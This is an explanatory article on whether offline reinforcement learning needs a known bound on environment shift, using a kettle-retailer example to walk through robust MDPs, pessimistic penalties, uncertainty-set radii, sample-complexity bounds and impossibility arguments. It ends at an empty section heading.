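# Must a learner know the size of an environment shift to build a robust policy from offline data?

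## What is an environment shift, and what would it mean to know its size?

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, builds a rule for making decisions from a fixed record of past decisions and their results, without trying anything out itself. The record may come from a hospital, a shop or a robot simulator. The rule may then be used somewhere that behaves differently, such as with other patients, another product or a physical robot. This difference is called an environment shift. Many methods for coping with it require the user to state beforehand how large the shift could be. Users often have no good way of knowing this, which raises the question of whether the requirement can be avoided.

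Whether a learner must know the size of the shift depends on the guarantee it has to meet. To guarantee that a rule will earn at least a certain amount in the new environment, the learner needs some upper limit on the shift. If it only has to do no worse than it would have done without the offline data, it needs no limit, because it can ignore the data. The hard cases lie between these two, where the learner should benefit from good data and ignore misleading data without being told which it has. Several impossibility theorems apply to these cases. Yang, Tan and Cheung (2025), in *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data*, proved one for the problem of finding the best of several options, as in a clinical trial, using old data that may be biased.

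### A new kettle and an old kettle's sales log

Zhang and Sinclair (2026), in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, motivate their work with a retailer who must plan stock for a new product but has sales data only for existing ones. The product might be a kettle. Every Monday, a shop manager counts the kettles on the shelf and orders some more. A week later, the manager has the week's profit and a new count. Ten shops have done this with the old kettle for fifty weeks, so the retailer has 500 records.

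The standard model for such a problem is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the count on the shelf), a set of actions (the size of the order), a reward (the week's profit) and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of finding s′ kettles next Monday after starting with s and ordering a. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on last month's stock. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "order up to twenty". Its value is the total reward it earns on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes this as the expected sum of γᵗ times the reward in period t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. A policy that earns $100 every week has a value of $1,000 when γ is 0.9. The suboptimality of a learned policy is the value of some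 comparison policy minus its own, both measured in the environment where the retailer will use the learned policy.

The 500 records are the offline dataset, or log. Each row holds a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The managers' ordering habits are the behaviour policy. Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that such data is attractive because it comes from the normal running of a system, so nobody has to experiment on patients or customers to get it. But the log limits what anyone can learn from it. If no manager ever ordered forty kettles at once, no row shows what happens after such an order.

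### Three problems under one name

Researchers use "distribution shift" for several problems. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Shi and Chi, 2022) applies the term to the joint effect of an old behaviour policy and an outdated environment. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Blanchet, Lu and colleagues, 2023) separates those two sources, which matters here because only the behaviour policy's effect can be detected in the logged data.

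Coverage is poor when the data contain few examples of choices a policy would often make. If the managers ordered forty kettles onto an empty shelf in 1% of the weeks, and a candidate policy would do so in 30% of them, only five rows of data are available to inform nearly a third of the policy's decisions. The ratio of the two frequencies is 30, and it would be infinite if the managers had never placed that order. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) defines a policy's concentrability coefficient as the largest such ratio over all pairs of state and action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that Rashidinejad and colleagues proved in 2021 that a number of records proportional to the best policy's coefficient is enough to find a nearly optimal policy. If the coefficient is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement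 on the behaviour policy.

Counting pairs of state and action, rather than whole histories, lets the learner use more of the data. Jiang and Xie give an example with one state and two actions, in which the behaviour policy chooses an action by tossing a fair coin every period. To evaluate the policy "always take action one" by reweighting whole histories, the learner can use only those in which the coin chose action one every time. Over ten periods that is one history in 1,024, which then carries a weight of 1,024, so the estimate is very noisy. Yet the problem is easy, because about half of all rows show what action one does, and counting by pairs uses all of those rows.

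The retailer can largely measure coverage from the log by counting the five rows. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, recommends estimating proxies for coverage, such as ratios of visit frequencies, and withholding a policy from use when they look bad. But nobody can compute the best policy's coefficient exactly while that policy is unknown, and even for a given candidate the learner has to estimate how often it would reach each state. A change of environment makes this estimate harder because the policy will then visit different states. Blanchet and colleagues therefore require data that also cover the states a robust policy would reach under the altered transition models.

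The environment shifts if the new kettle sells faster than the old one, so that the same order onto the same shelf has different consequences, or if it carries a larger margin, so that the rewards change. More data about the old kettle would describe its behaviour more precisely but wouldn't show how the new one differs. Blanchet and colleagues note that ordinary offline methods assume the data come from the environment where the policy will run, which is false for a robot trained in simulation. *DARA* (Liu, Zhang and Wang, 2022) gives the example of a doctor who has few records of one patient and many of others with the same illness who respond somewhat differently.

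Liu and colleagues also define dynamics shift formally. In their definition, it occurs when at least one transition that the policy would make under the model estimated from the data has a different probability in that model than in the target environment. Any finite log from an environment with random transitions would then show a shift even when nothing has changed, because estimates from finite samples are always slightly off. They avoid this problem by assuming deterministic environments. It seems cleaner to reserve "environment shift" for a difference between the true environments and to treat estimation error separately, since estimation error shrinks as the log grows and the shift does not.

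In general, a learner cannot determine the size of this shift from the log. A new kettle might sell exactly like the old one or twice as fast, and the old kettle's log would be the same in either case. Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, base their impossibility theorem on a similar pair of problems, which have identically distributed offline data but different best actions.

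The remaining case is false records. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) models them with an adversary who inspects the clean log and replaces up to a fraction ε of its rows with anything, before the learner sees it. With ε at 0.02, the adversary can rewrite up to ten of the retailer's 500 rows. That is enough to falsify all five rows about forty-kettle orders, so a log with thin coverage is also easy to corrupt. This can happen even if the retailer isn't launching a new product and the policy runs in the same environment that produced the clean rows.

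Data corruption is hard to measure for much the same reason as environment shift. If orders of forty kettles look unusually profitable, they may really be profitable or someone may have tampered with the rows, and the same log is consistent with both. Tampering is easy to catch when it leaves an impossible value, such as a negative stock count, but usually not when the false values are plausible.

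### Putting a number on the difference

Measuring the size of an environment shift requires choosing a measure, and the choice affects the number more than one might expect. Suppose a shelf holds ten kettles and the manager orders none. Each week is either quiet or busy, and three weeks in four are quiet for the old kettle, but one in four is quiet for the new one. The chances for next Monday's count are then as follows.

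| | 10 left | 5 left | 0 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet week | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| A busy week | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Old kettle, average week | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| New kettle, average week | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. For the two kettles, it is half of 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20, or 0.20. It equals the largest difference in the probability of any event. Here that event is an empty shelf, which has a 20% chance with the old kettle and a 40% chance with the new. If an empty shelf costs $500 in lost sales, the expected weekly loss doubles from $100 to $200. A full transition model (or transition kernel) has one such distribution for every pair of state and action, and authors commonly take the largest distance over all pairs. Some use the sum without halving it, called the L1 distance, which is 0.40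 here.

Shi and Chi measure the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead. It averages the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probabilities, weighted by the new ones. For the kettles, it is about 0.11. It becomes infinite if the new product can reach a state that the old one never could.

Zhang and Sinclair measure the distance between model parameters. In their linear mixture model, every transition probability is a weighted sum of known components, and the weights are the unknown parameters. If the components are quiet and busy weeks, the old kettle's weights are (0.75, 0.25) and the new kettle's are (0.25, 0.75). The straight-line distance between them is about 0.71.

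So a single shift has size 0.20, 0.40, 0.11 or 0.71, depending on the measure. A user who declares "at most 0.15" is correct only if the measure is Kullback–Leibler divergence. A limit in one measure can sometimes be converted to another, but the conversion loses precision. Zhang and Sinclair show that when each transition probability is a separate parameter, an L1 limit on every pair of state and action implies a limit on parameter distance that is larger by a factor of up to the square root of the number of pairs. Twenty stock levels and five order sizes make 100 pairs, so an L1 limit of 0.4 becomes a parameter limit of 4.

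Bandit problems have a simpler measure. A bandit is a decision problem with a single state, where each action, or "arm", gives a random reward with a fixed mean. Cheung and Lyu's example is a company that launches a product in Singapore and has sales data from the United States. Suppose the company is choosing between two prices. In the American data, the low price earned an average of $60 a day and the high price $50, over enough days that sampling error hardly matters. If the low price would earn an average of $45 a day in Singapore, the gap in that arm's mean reward is $15. Cheung and Lyu call a number V a valid bias bound for an arm if V is at least as large as this gap.

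How useful the American data are depends on V. If V is $4 for both prices, the low price earns at least $56 in Singapore and the high price at most $54, so the company can choose the low price without a trial. (In this example the true gap is $15, so the assumption that V is $4 would be false.) If V is $20, the low price might earn only $40 and the high price as much as $70, so the company can't tell from the American data which price would earn more in Singapore.

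The corruption level ε measures how many rows are corrupted, not the distance between environments. A profit figure that is wrong by a cent counts as much toward ε as one that is wrong by a million dollars.

### What "knowing" might mean, and what it is for

For simplicity, we can assume that the kettles' total variation distance of 0.20 is the largest over all pairs of state and action. Knowing the size of the shift could then mean knowing that exact figure, which hardly anyone with an unreleased product does. Exact knowledge matters mainly as a standard of comparison in theorems about how much better a learner could do if it were told the size. Even then, the learner wouldn't know the direction of the change, because a distance of 0.20 fits both a new kettle that sells faster than the old one and one that sells slower.

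More often, knowing the size means having a valid upper bound on it. Zhang and Sinclair assume a known constant Δ that the parameter distance does not exceed, and describe this assumption as standard in their field. For the kettles, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.90 are all valid bounds. So is 1, because total variation distance never exceeds 1. Similarly, a bandit learner can always set V to infinity. Every learner therefore has a valid bound under these measures, but it may not have one small enough to rule anything out.

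A retailer with weaker knowledge might know only that the distance is at most 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4, but not which. The largest candidate is still a valid bound, so a cautious retailer can plan for 0.4. But if the new kettle sells exactly like the old one, planning for 0.4 may cost the retailer money every week.

How much this helps depends on the learner's goal. One goal is a certificate, which is a guaranteed minimum for the policy's value in the new environment. In Shi and Chi's version, the learner looks for the policy with the best worst-case value over all transition models within a given distance of the one that generated the data. Any valid upper bound on the shift is enough for this, though a looser bound gives a lower guaranteed value. With only the trivial bound, the possible environments include one where nobody buys the kettle, so the guaranteed value of any policy that places orders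 is a loss. The retailer could compute a worst case for bounds of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on, but it would still need a bound on the actual shift to know which result applies.

A more ambitious goal is a policy nearly as good as the one the learner would have built had it known the true size. A method that achieves this without knowing the size is called adaptive. A valid bound on the size is not enough for this goal, because a retailer who plans for a shift of 0.9 when the true size is 0.2 has a valid guarantee but may have a very cautious policy. Most of the impossibility theorems concern this goal. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, proved that adapting to an unknown corruption level is impossible in general when the log lacks full coverage.

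The most modest goal is to do no worse than a stated baseline. Zhang and Sinclair compare their algorithm with a learner that ignores the log and learns from scratch in the new environment. Their guarantee on regret, the reward lost relative to the best policy summed over all rounds, is never worse than that learner's, up to logarithmic factors, and it is better when the shift is small and the coverage good. The algorithm does take Δ as an input, but safety alone would not require it. When Cheung and Lyu set V to infinity, their own method becomes UCB, a standard bandit algorithm that doesn't use old data, so it is exactly as safe as UCB. It needs a finite bound to improve on UCB. Similarly, a retailer that cannot experiment can match the managers' old ordering rule by keeping it, however the new kettle sells. But to be sure that another rule would do better, the retailer has to know something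 about how the new kettle differs from the old.

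## How do robust and pessimistic methods use the size when it is given?

A retailer who has a bound on the shift can plan for the worst new kettle that the bound allows. The standard framework for this is the robust Markov decision process, in which an uncertainty set takes the place of the single transition model. The set contains every model within a given distance, the radius ρ, of the nominal model, which here describes the old kettle. To obtain the certificate described earlier, the learner uses a valid shift bound as the radius and looks for the policy with the best worst-case value:

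max over policies π of [ min over models P in the set of (value of π under P) ]

At a radius of 0 the set contains only the nominal model, and the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process.

### The robust Bellman update

An uncertainty set usually contains infinitely many models, so a learner can't check them one at a time. Most methods therefore assume that the set is rectangular, which means it allows any combination of next-state distributions as long as the distribution for each state-action pair is within ρ of the nominal one. The learner can then look for the worst distribution for each pair separately.

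This assumption can make a plan more cautious than it needs to be. Demand for a real kettle doesn't depend on how many the manager ordered, but a rectangular set also contains models in which demand is high after small orders, when the shop runs out, and low after large ones, when stock is left over. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2025) uses a non-rectangular set instead. Such problems are NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. The running time of the paper's method for evaluating a policy grows exponentially with the number of states and actions, although the method worked well in experiments.

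With a rectangular set, the learner can adapt the standard way of solving a Markov decision process, the Bellman update. The ordinary update sets the value of an action to its immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. The learner repeats this for all pairs until the values stop changing or, if the problem has a last period, works backwards from it. The robust update replaces the average with the smallest average that any distribution in the ball can give:

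Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min { Σ p(s′) v(s′) : p within ρ of P(· | s, a) }

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, P is the nominal model, and v(s′) is the value of the best action in state s′.

Suppose an order can lead to three states next Monday, worth 10, 6 and 0 in hundreds of dollars, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the old kettle. The ordinary average is 5 + 1.8 + 0 = 6.8. A total variation radius of 0.1 allows a tenth of the probability to move between states, and the most harmful move is from the best state to the worst.

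| Total variation radius | Worst probabilities for 10, 6 and 0 | Worst-case average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 6.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 3.8 |
| 0.8 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

A radius of 0.1 in Kullback–Leibler divergence lowers the average further, to about 5.0. Unlike a total variation ball, a Kullback–Leibler ball can only reweight transitions that were possible with the old kettle.

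The radius limits the environment shift at each step rather than the total shift over the whole plan, so the worst-case losses accumulate from step to step.

It may seem that computing these minimums takes data from every model in the set, when the log comes from only one. Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, avoid this with a dual formula, an equivalent problem whose only average is over the nominal model. When the lowest next-state value is 0 and the distance is total variation, the worst-case average equals

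max over η of [ (1 − ρ)η − E(η − v)₊ ]

where (η − v)₊ is the amount by which the next state's value falls short of η, or zero if it doesn't. In the example, the best choice of η is 10. The old kettle's average shortfall below 10 is 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 10, or 3.2. The formula then gives 9 − 3.2 = 5.8 at a radius of 0.1 and 7 − 3.2 = 3.8 at 0.3, as in the table. The retailer can estimate the 3.2 from the log, but has to supply ρ.

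### Pessimism about sampling error

So far we have treated the old kettle's probabilities as known, but in practice the learner estimates them, and the action with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated. Li, Kuhn and Sutter describe this as a case of the optimizer's curse and note that it arises even when each estimate is right on average.

Suppose a learner estimates from 100 rows that ordering ten kettles is worth 6.8, and from five rows that ordering forty is worth 9. The second estimate could easily be a fluke. A pessimistic learner subtracts from each estimate a penalty that shrinks as the number of rows grows, for example 10 divided by the square root of that number. The order of ten scores 6.8 − 1 = 5.8 and the order of forty scores 9 − 4.5 = 4.5, so the learner orders ten. With four times as many rows, each penalty would be half as large.

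The guarantee behind this method needs one condition, which Wang and Zou (2023), in *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe as crucial to the design of such penalties. At every pair of state and action, the penalty b(s, a) must be at least as large as the error in the estimated future value. If it is, the learned policy's suboptimality is at most twice the penalty that the comparison policy would meet on average:

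suboptimality ≤ 2 · E[ Σ γᵗ b(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The average is over the states and actions that the comparison policy would visit in the true environment.

The penalty at least cancels any overestimate, so the learner's penalised value is never higher than its policy's true value. In each state, the learner chose the action with the highest penalised value, so that value is at least the penalised value of the comparison policy's action. The latter can be too low by at most the estimation error plus the penalty, a total of at most 2b. Adding up these shortfalls along the comparison policy's path gives the bound.

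Only the penalties on that path affect the bound. In this one-step example, the bound is 2 if the comparison policy orders ten kettles, however few orders of forty the log contains. If the policy orders forty, the bound is about 9. A pessimistic method can therefore do well with data that cover one good policy, even if they leave out most other actions.

The condition concerns the error in the environment where the policy will run. If the new kettle is at a total variation distance of 0.20 from the old one, and next-state values range from 0 to 10, the average next-state value estimated from the old kettle can be wrong by 2 even after a million rows. With that many rows, a penalty based on sampling error would be close to zero, and the lemma would no longer apply. A retailer with a valid shift bound of 0.20 could fix this by adding 2 to every penalty, much as a learner with possibly corrupted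 rows can add a term based on the corruption level.

### Computing a radius from the log

A penalty and a radius can amount to the same subtraction. In the examples, a penalty of 1 and a total variation radius of 0.1 both lowered 6.8 to 5.8. Wang and Zou use a robust Markov decision process to deal with sampling error, in place of an explicit penalty. They give each pair its own radius, computed from N(s, a), the number of rows about that pair:

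R(s, a) = min { 1, √( S · log(SA/δ) / (8 · N(s, a)) ) }

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the chance of failure that the user accepts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the balls contain the true distribution at every state-action pair. The user needs the counts and must choose δ, but needs no prior knowledge of the environment.

With twenty stock levels, five order sizes and δ at 0.05, the formula requires twenty rows per pair to bring the radius below 1 and about 1,900 to bring it down to 0.1. The retailer's 500 records average five rows per pair, and with so few the ball still contains every possible distribution.

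Wang and Zou show that such balls are larger than necessary. A good policy requires a worst-case value that is not much above the true one, and this can hold even if the true model lies outside the set. Their second construction uses smaller chi-square divergence balls that may exclude the true model. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this reduces the number of records needed for a suboptimality of α from S²C/((1 − γ)⁴α²) to SC/((1 − γ)³α²), where C is a coverage coefficient like the one defined earlier. With twenty states and a γ of 0.9, this is a 200-fold reduction. The smaller number matches the known lower bound for offline learning, but only once the dataset exceeds a certain minimum size.

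Counting fails when states are continuous, because hardly any state occurs twice. In *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chenreddy and Delage (2026) instead train several neural networks, or one network that can produce many estimates, and treat disagreement among the estimates as a sign of sparse data. They build uncertainty sets of plausible action values, not transition models, and choose the radius so that the set covers a given share of the estimates, 90% in most of their experiments.

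Chenreddy and Delage mainly compare their method with SAC-N, which takes the lowest estimate for each action. In a simulated moon-landing task with only 1,000 logged transitions, their version with a 90% ellipsoidal set scored 97 and SAC-N scored 69, on a scale where a reference policy scores 100. With 100,000 transitions, the scores were 104 and 98. So the shape and size of the set mattered most when data were scarce. On the smallest logs of their simpler test problems, covering all the estimates worked less well than covering 90%, probably because a few outlying networks made the learner too cautious. They leave finite-sample guarantees to future work.

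In Li, Kuhn and Sutter's method, the user sets the radius to the rate at which they want the probability of overestimating the reward to fall as the log grows. Like δ or the 90% share, the radius reflects how cautious the user wants to be about random errors in the data.

None of these radii covers a change of environment. Wang and Zou, for example, assume that the policy will run in the same environment that produced the rows. If the environment changes, collecting more data can remove protection that a small log provided by accident. With five rows per pair, the count-based ball contains the new kettle's distribution only because it contains every distribution. At about 475 rows, the radius falls to 0.20. With many more rows, the ball shrinks around the old kettle's distribution and excludes the new kettle's.

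### Using both kinds of caution

A learner with a limited log and a changing environment therefore has two sources of error to cover. Shi and Chi cover both with an algorithm named DRVI-LCB, whose inputs are the log, the reward function and the radius. It plans for a fixed number of steps, H, and works backwards from the last. At each pair it estimates the nominal probabilities by counting, finds the worst-case average over a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius ρ, and subtracts a penalty for sampling error. The penalty is proportional to

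(H/ρ) · √( log(KHS/δ) / (p̂ · N(s, a)) )

where K is the number of logged episodes and p̂ is the smallest non-zero probability estimated for that pair. Its maximum is H, the highest total reward possible when each step pays at most 1, and pairs that never occur in the log receive this maximum.

The radius ρ affects this algorithm's value estimates in two opposing ways. A smaller ρ shrinks the ball, which raises the estimates, but it also increases the penalty, which lowers them. When the log is short, the second effect can be larger, so declaring a smaller shift doesn't always produce a less cautious policy. An ordinary penalty would not work here because errors in the estimated probabilities affect the worst-case average nonlinearly.

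DRVI-LCB keeps a table with an entry for every state, which is impractical for problems like controlling a walking robot. The robust fitted Q-iteration of Panaganti and colleagues replaces the table with two fitted functions, one for the action values and one for the best η at each state-action pair. In each round, the learner first fits η by minimising the average of (η − v)₊ − (1 − ρ)η over the log. It then uses the fitted η to compute a robust target for each row and fits new action values to those targets by least squares. The user has to choose the radius ρ even though it isn't in the algorithm's formal list of inputs, because it appears in the formulas for both steps and in the range of values that η may take.

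This method doesn't penalize states and actions with little data, and its guarantee rests on the strong assumption that the log covers the states and actions that any policy would visit in the nominal environment. It also assumes a "fail state" that gives zero reward forever, such as a robot that has fallen and can't get up, so that the lowest possible value is known to be 0. Panaganti and colleagues tested the method on a simulated hopping robot by changing the stiffness of its leg joints after training. As the change grew, their policy's average reward stayed almost level at first, then fell more slowly than the rewards of the non-robust policies.

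Blanchet and colleagues call the combination of the two kinds of caution "double pessimism", and their algorithm P2MPO keeps them separate. It first builds a confidence region, a set of models that fit the log well. For each model in that region, it then considers all the altered models in an uncertainty set around it. A policy's score is its lowest value over both choices:

min over P in the confidence region of [ min over P′ in the uncertainty set of P of (value of π under P′) ]

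A formula based on the number of logged episodes, n, sets the size of the confidence region, which shrinks as n grows. The user supplies the radius of the uncertainty set as part of a rule, Φ.

Suppose the retailer uses a simplified version with one ball of each kind. The log leaves a total variation uncertainty of 0.1 about the old kettle, and the shift bound is 0.3. Together they allow a distance of 0.4 from the estimated distribution, which lowers the average in the earlier example from 6.8 to a worst case of 2.8. If the estimate stays at 6.8, more data about the old kettle can raise the worst case towards 3.8 but no further, because the shift bound alone accounts for a reduction of 3.

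### How much data does each radius require?

The radius also affects how many records the learner needs. In the following table, α is the allowed gap between the learned policy's worst-case value and the best possible worst-case value, and C is a coverage coefficient, which the papers define somewhat differently. The bounds leave out constants and most logarithmic factors.

| Method | Distance | Number of records that is enough |
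|---|---|---|
| DRVI-LCB | Kullback–Leibler | SCH⁵ / (pρ²α²) |
| Robust fitted Q-iteration | Total variation | CL / (ρ²α²(1 − γ)⁶) |
| P2MPO, finite states | Kullback–Leibler | S²ACH⁵ · exp(2H/λ) / (ρ²α²) |
| P2MPO, finite states | Total variation | S²ACH⁵ / α² |

In the first row, p is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model under the best robust policy. L is the logarithm of the number of candidate functions, and λ comes from an extra assumption that P2MPO requires for Kullback–Leibler balls. DRVI-LCB also has a discounted version, with the bound SC/(p(1 − γ)⁴ρ²α²).

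Three of these bounds contain 1/ρ², so halving the radius quadruples the requirement. This is odd for very small radii, because at a radius of 0 the problem is an ordinary one that needs only a finite amount of data. Shi and Chi's lower bounds, which hold for every possible method, partly explain this. For radii up to 1/(20H), a learner needs at least about SCH⁴/α² records. This is at least as many as the ordinary problem needs, but the expression doesn't contain ρ. For radii close to log(1/p), the lower bound is SCH³/(pρ²α²), which differs from the upper bound only by a factor of H². So the 1/ρ² is unavoidable for some large radii, but nobody has shown that it is for small ones. Shi and Chi also report a later result by other researchers, for learners with access to a simulator, in which the requirement stops depending on the radius once the radius is small enough, but its dependence on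 p is worse.

The 1/ρ² in the bound for robust fitted Q-iteration may also come from the analysis. It is tied to the range allowed for η, which extends to 2/(ρ(1 − γ)) and so is very wide for small radii. But the best η never exceeds the highest next-state value, and in the worked example it was 10 at both radii. P2MPO's bound for total variation has no explicit ρ, which also suggests that the 1/ρ² comes from the analysis.

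The radius still affects that bound through C, because Blanchet and colleagues require coverage under every altered model, and a larger set contains more models. This requirement is demanding with total variation, because any positive radius lets some probability move to any state. The log must then contain the robust policy's action in essentially every state, including stock levels that the old kettle never produced. A Kullback–Leibler ball avoids this problem because it adds no new transitions.

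The smaller number of records in the table is a poor reason to choose a large radius, because the gap α is relative to the best worst-case value at that radius, and this value falls as the radius grows. In the worked example, the worst-case average is 0 at a total variation radius of 0.8. If the same were true of every order, the retailer could find the best robust policy by comparing immediate profits, with hardly any data on what happens next. That policy would easily come within α of the best worst-case value, but the value would be so low that the guarantee would be of little use.

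*Sample-Efficient Tabular Self-Play for Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) extends these results to games between two players with opposite interests, such as two retailers competing for a fixed number of customers. Each player has its own uncertainty set and radius, and plans for the worst model in that set. The aim is to find a robust Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can improve its worst case by changing only its own policy.

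For total variation sets, they show that about SC(A + B)H⁴f/α² records are enough, where A and B are the two players' numbers of actions. An earlier algorithm needed a number of records proportional to S²AB, so with five actions each, the action term falls from 25 to 10. The factor f is the smallest of H and the values of (Hρ − 1 + (1 − ρ)ᴴ)/ρ² at the two radii ρ. It hardly varies in practice. With a horizon of ten steps, f is 10 unless a radius exceeds about 0.88, and it never drops below 9.

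The lower bound depends more strongly on the radius than the upper bound does. When the smaller of the two radii is below about 1/H, at least SC(A + B)H⁴/α² records are necessary. Above that, the figure is SC(A + B)H³/α² divided by the smaller radius, so it falls as that radius grows. Because the upper bound stays almost flat, the two bounds together don't show whether a larger radius reduces the data needed. An extension to more players, whose interests need not be opposed, replaces A + B with the sum of the players' action counts and uses a separate radius for each player.

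## Can a fixed dataset reveal how far the deployment environment will differ?

If every record in a dataset comes from the old environment, the dataset can't reveal how different the new one will be. The argument for this has four steps:

1. The old environment and the behaviour policy determine how likely each possible log is.
2. The new environment plays no part in producing the log, so these probabilities are the same whether it differs from the old one greatly, slightly or not at all.
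3. The learner computes its policy from the log, perhaps with the help of random numbers. Its chance of ending up with any particular policy is therefore the same for every size of shift.
4. The value of that policy does depend on the new environment. If different shifts call for different policies, the learner can't be right about all of them.

The size of the shift is what econometricians call an identification problem, which neither a different learning method nor more records would solve. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) contrasts such problems with statistical imprecision, the error that comes from seeing only a finite sample. Imprecision vanishes as the sample grows, but an identification problem would remain even if the researcher knew the exact distribution of the data, though a better kind of data may help. Errors in the nominal model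 are a matter of imprecision.

Suppose a retailer considers shifts of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 between the old kettle and the new one equally likely, whatever the old kettle was like. The log is equally probable under all three shifts, so Bayes's rule returns the retailer's original probabilities. Xie, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) call this posterior collapse in *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets*. The log could change those probabilities only if the retailer also assumed a link between the two products, for example that products with erratic sales tend to have very different successors. A log about one product can't test that assumption.

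### A safe action and a risky one

Suppose a learner must choose between two actions. The safe one yields a reward of 0.5 in every environment. The risky one averaged 0.8 over so many logged records that sampling error hardly matters, and it will yield 0.8 − d after a shift of size d, where d can be anything from 0 to 0.8.

| Shift d | Risky action pays | Loss from playing safe | Loss from taking the risk |
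|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

A learner that knows d takes the risk when d is below 0.3 and plays safe otherwise, so it loses nothing. A learner that doesn't know d can lose up to 0.3 if it always plays safe and up to 0.5 if it always takes the risk.

The learner only needs to know whether d is above or below 0.3, not its exact value. A valid shift bound of 0.25 is therefore as good as the exact value. A valid bound of 0.4 doesn't settle the choice, but it reduces the risky action's maximum loss from 0.5 to 0.1.

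### The loss that no learner can avoid

A learner could also take the risk only some of the time. To see how much this can help, suppose that one possible environment favours action A by a gap of g₁ and another favours action B by g₂. Let q be the probability that the learner chooses B, over the randomness in the log and any random numbers the learner uses. The log has the same distribution in both environments, so q is also the same in both.

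The learner's expected loss is q·g₁ in the first environment and (1 − q)·g₂ in the second. Now take a weighted average of the two losses, with weights g₂/(g₁ + g₂) and g₁/(g₁ + g₂):

[ g₂ · q·g₁ + g₁ · (1 − q)·g₂ ] / (g₁ + g₂) = g₁·g₂ / (g₁ + g₂)

This weighted average does not depend on the probability q. The larger of the two losses is at least their weighted average, so every learner, randomised or not, loses at least g₁g₂/(g₁ + g₂) in one of the two environments.

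In the example, shifts of 0 and 0.8 give gaps of 0.3 and 0.5, so the unavoidable loss is 0.15/0.8, or about 0.19. A learner that takes the risk with probability 0.375 loses this much in both cases. A valid shift bound of 0.4 doesn't settle whether to take the risk, but it reduces the second gap to 0.1 and the unavoidable loss to 0.075.

The same formula applies to dollar losses. Suppose small orders earn $60 a week more than large ones if the new kettle sells like the old one, and large orders earn $120 a week more if it sells twice as fast. However the retailer uses the old log to choose, in one of those cases the retailer will earn an average of at least $40 a week less than the better order size would have earned.

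The unavoidable loss is always between half the smaller gap and the whole of it, so it is large only if both mistakes cause large losses. Xie and colleagues describe a robot that has to insert a peg of unknown size into one of two boxes. The nearer box takes only small pegs and the farther one takes all sizes. After a few movements the robot can work out how strongly its motors respond, but it can learn the peg's size only by trying it in a box. If the robot loses one point for going to the farther box and twenty for a failed insertion, the formula gives an unavoidable loss of about 0.95. By always choosing the farther box, the robot loses at most one point without knowing the peg's size, which is almost as good.

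### More data can make a wrong choice more certain

In the earlier example of a launch in Singapore, the low price earned more than the high price in the American data. The obvious rule is to choose whichever price did better in that data. Manski (2019), in *Statistical inference for statistical decisions*, analyses this rule for medical treatments when the patients with recorded outcomes may differ from the rest. As the sample grows, the probability of choosing the wrong treatment goes to zero if the treatment that does better among the recorded patients is also better for the whole population, and to one if it is worse.

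So if the high price would earn more in Singapore, a company with only a few noisy days of American sales might choose it by luck, but one with ten years of American sales almost certainly won't.

Manski also describes a case in which a large sample has no advantage. The planner may divide patients between two treatments, and the outcomes lie within known limits. Each record contains at most the outcome of the treatment that the patient received, and nothing is known about the missing outcomes. If the planner wants to minimize the largest possible expected loss, one randomly drawn patient for each treatment is as good as any number. The result concerns only the worst case, and its conditions are narrow but not unusual, since most hospital records contain only the outcomes of the treatments that doctors chose.

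In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) consider a planner who uses data with normally distributed errors to choose between a new policy and the status quo. For some range of data distributions, the new policy could be either better or worse than the status quo. Under these conditions, they prove that every decision rule is admissible, meaning that no other rule does at least as well in all circumstances and better in some. This includes a rule that adopts the policy only when its estimated effect is harmful.

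Suppose we replace the perverse rule with one that adopts the policy more often under one of those data distributions. The new rule does better if the policy helps and worse if it harms, and the data are compatible with both. A rule that adopts the policy less often has the opposite problem. A planner can still reject the perverse rule, but needs a reason from outside the data, such as a belief that the effect won't change sign or a criterion for weighing one possible loss against another.

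### Shifts that leave the best policy alone

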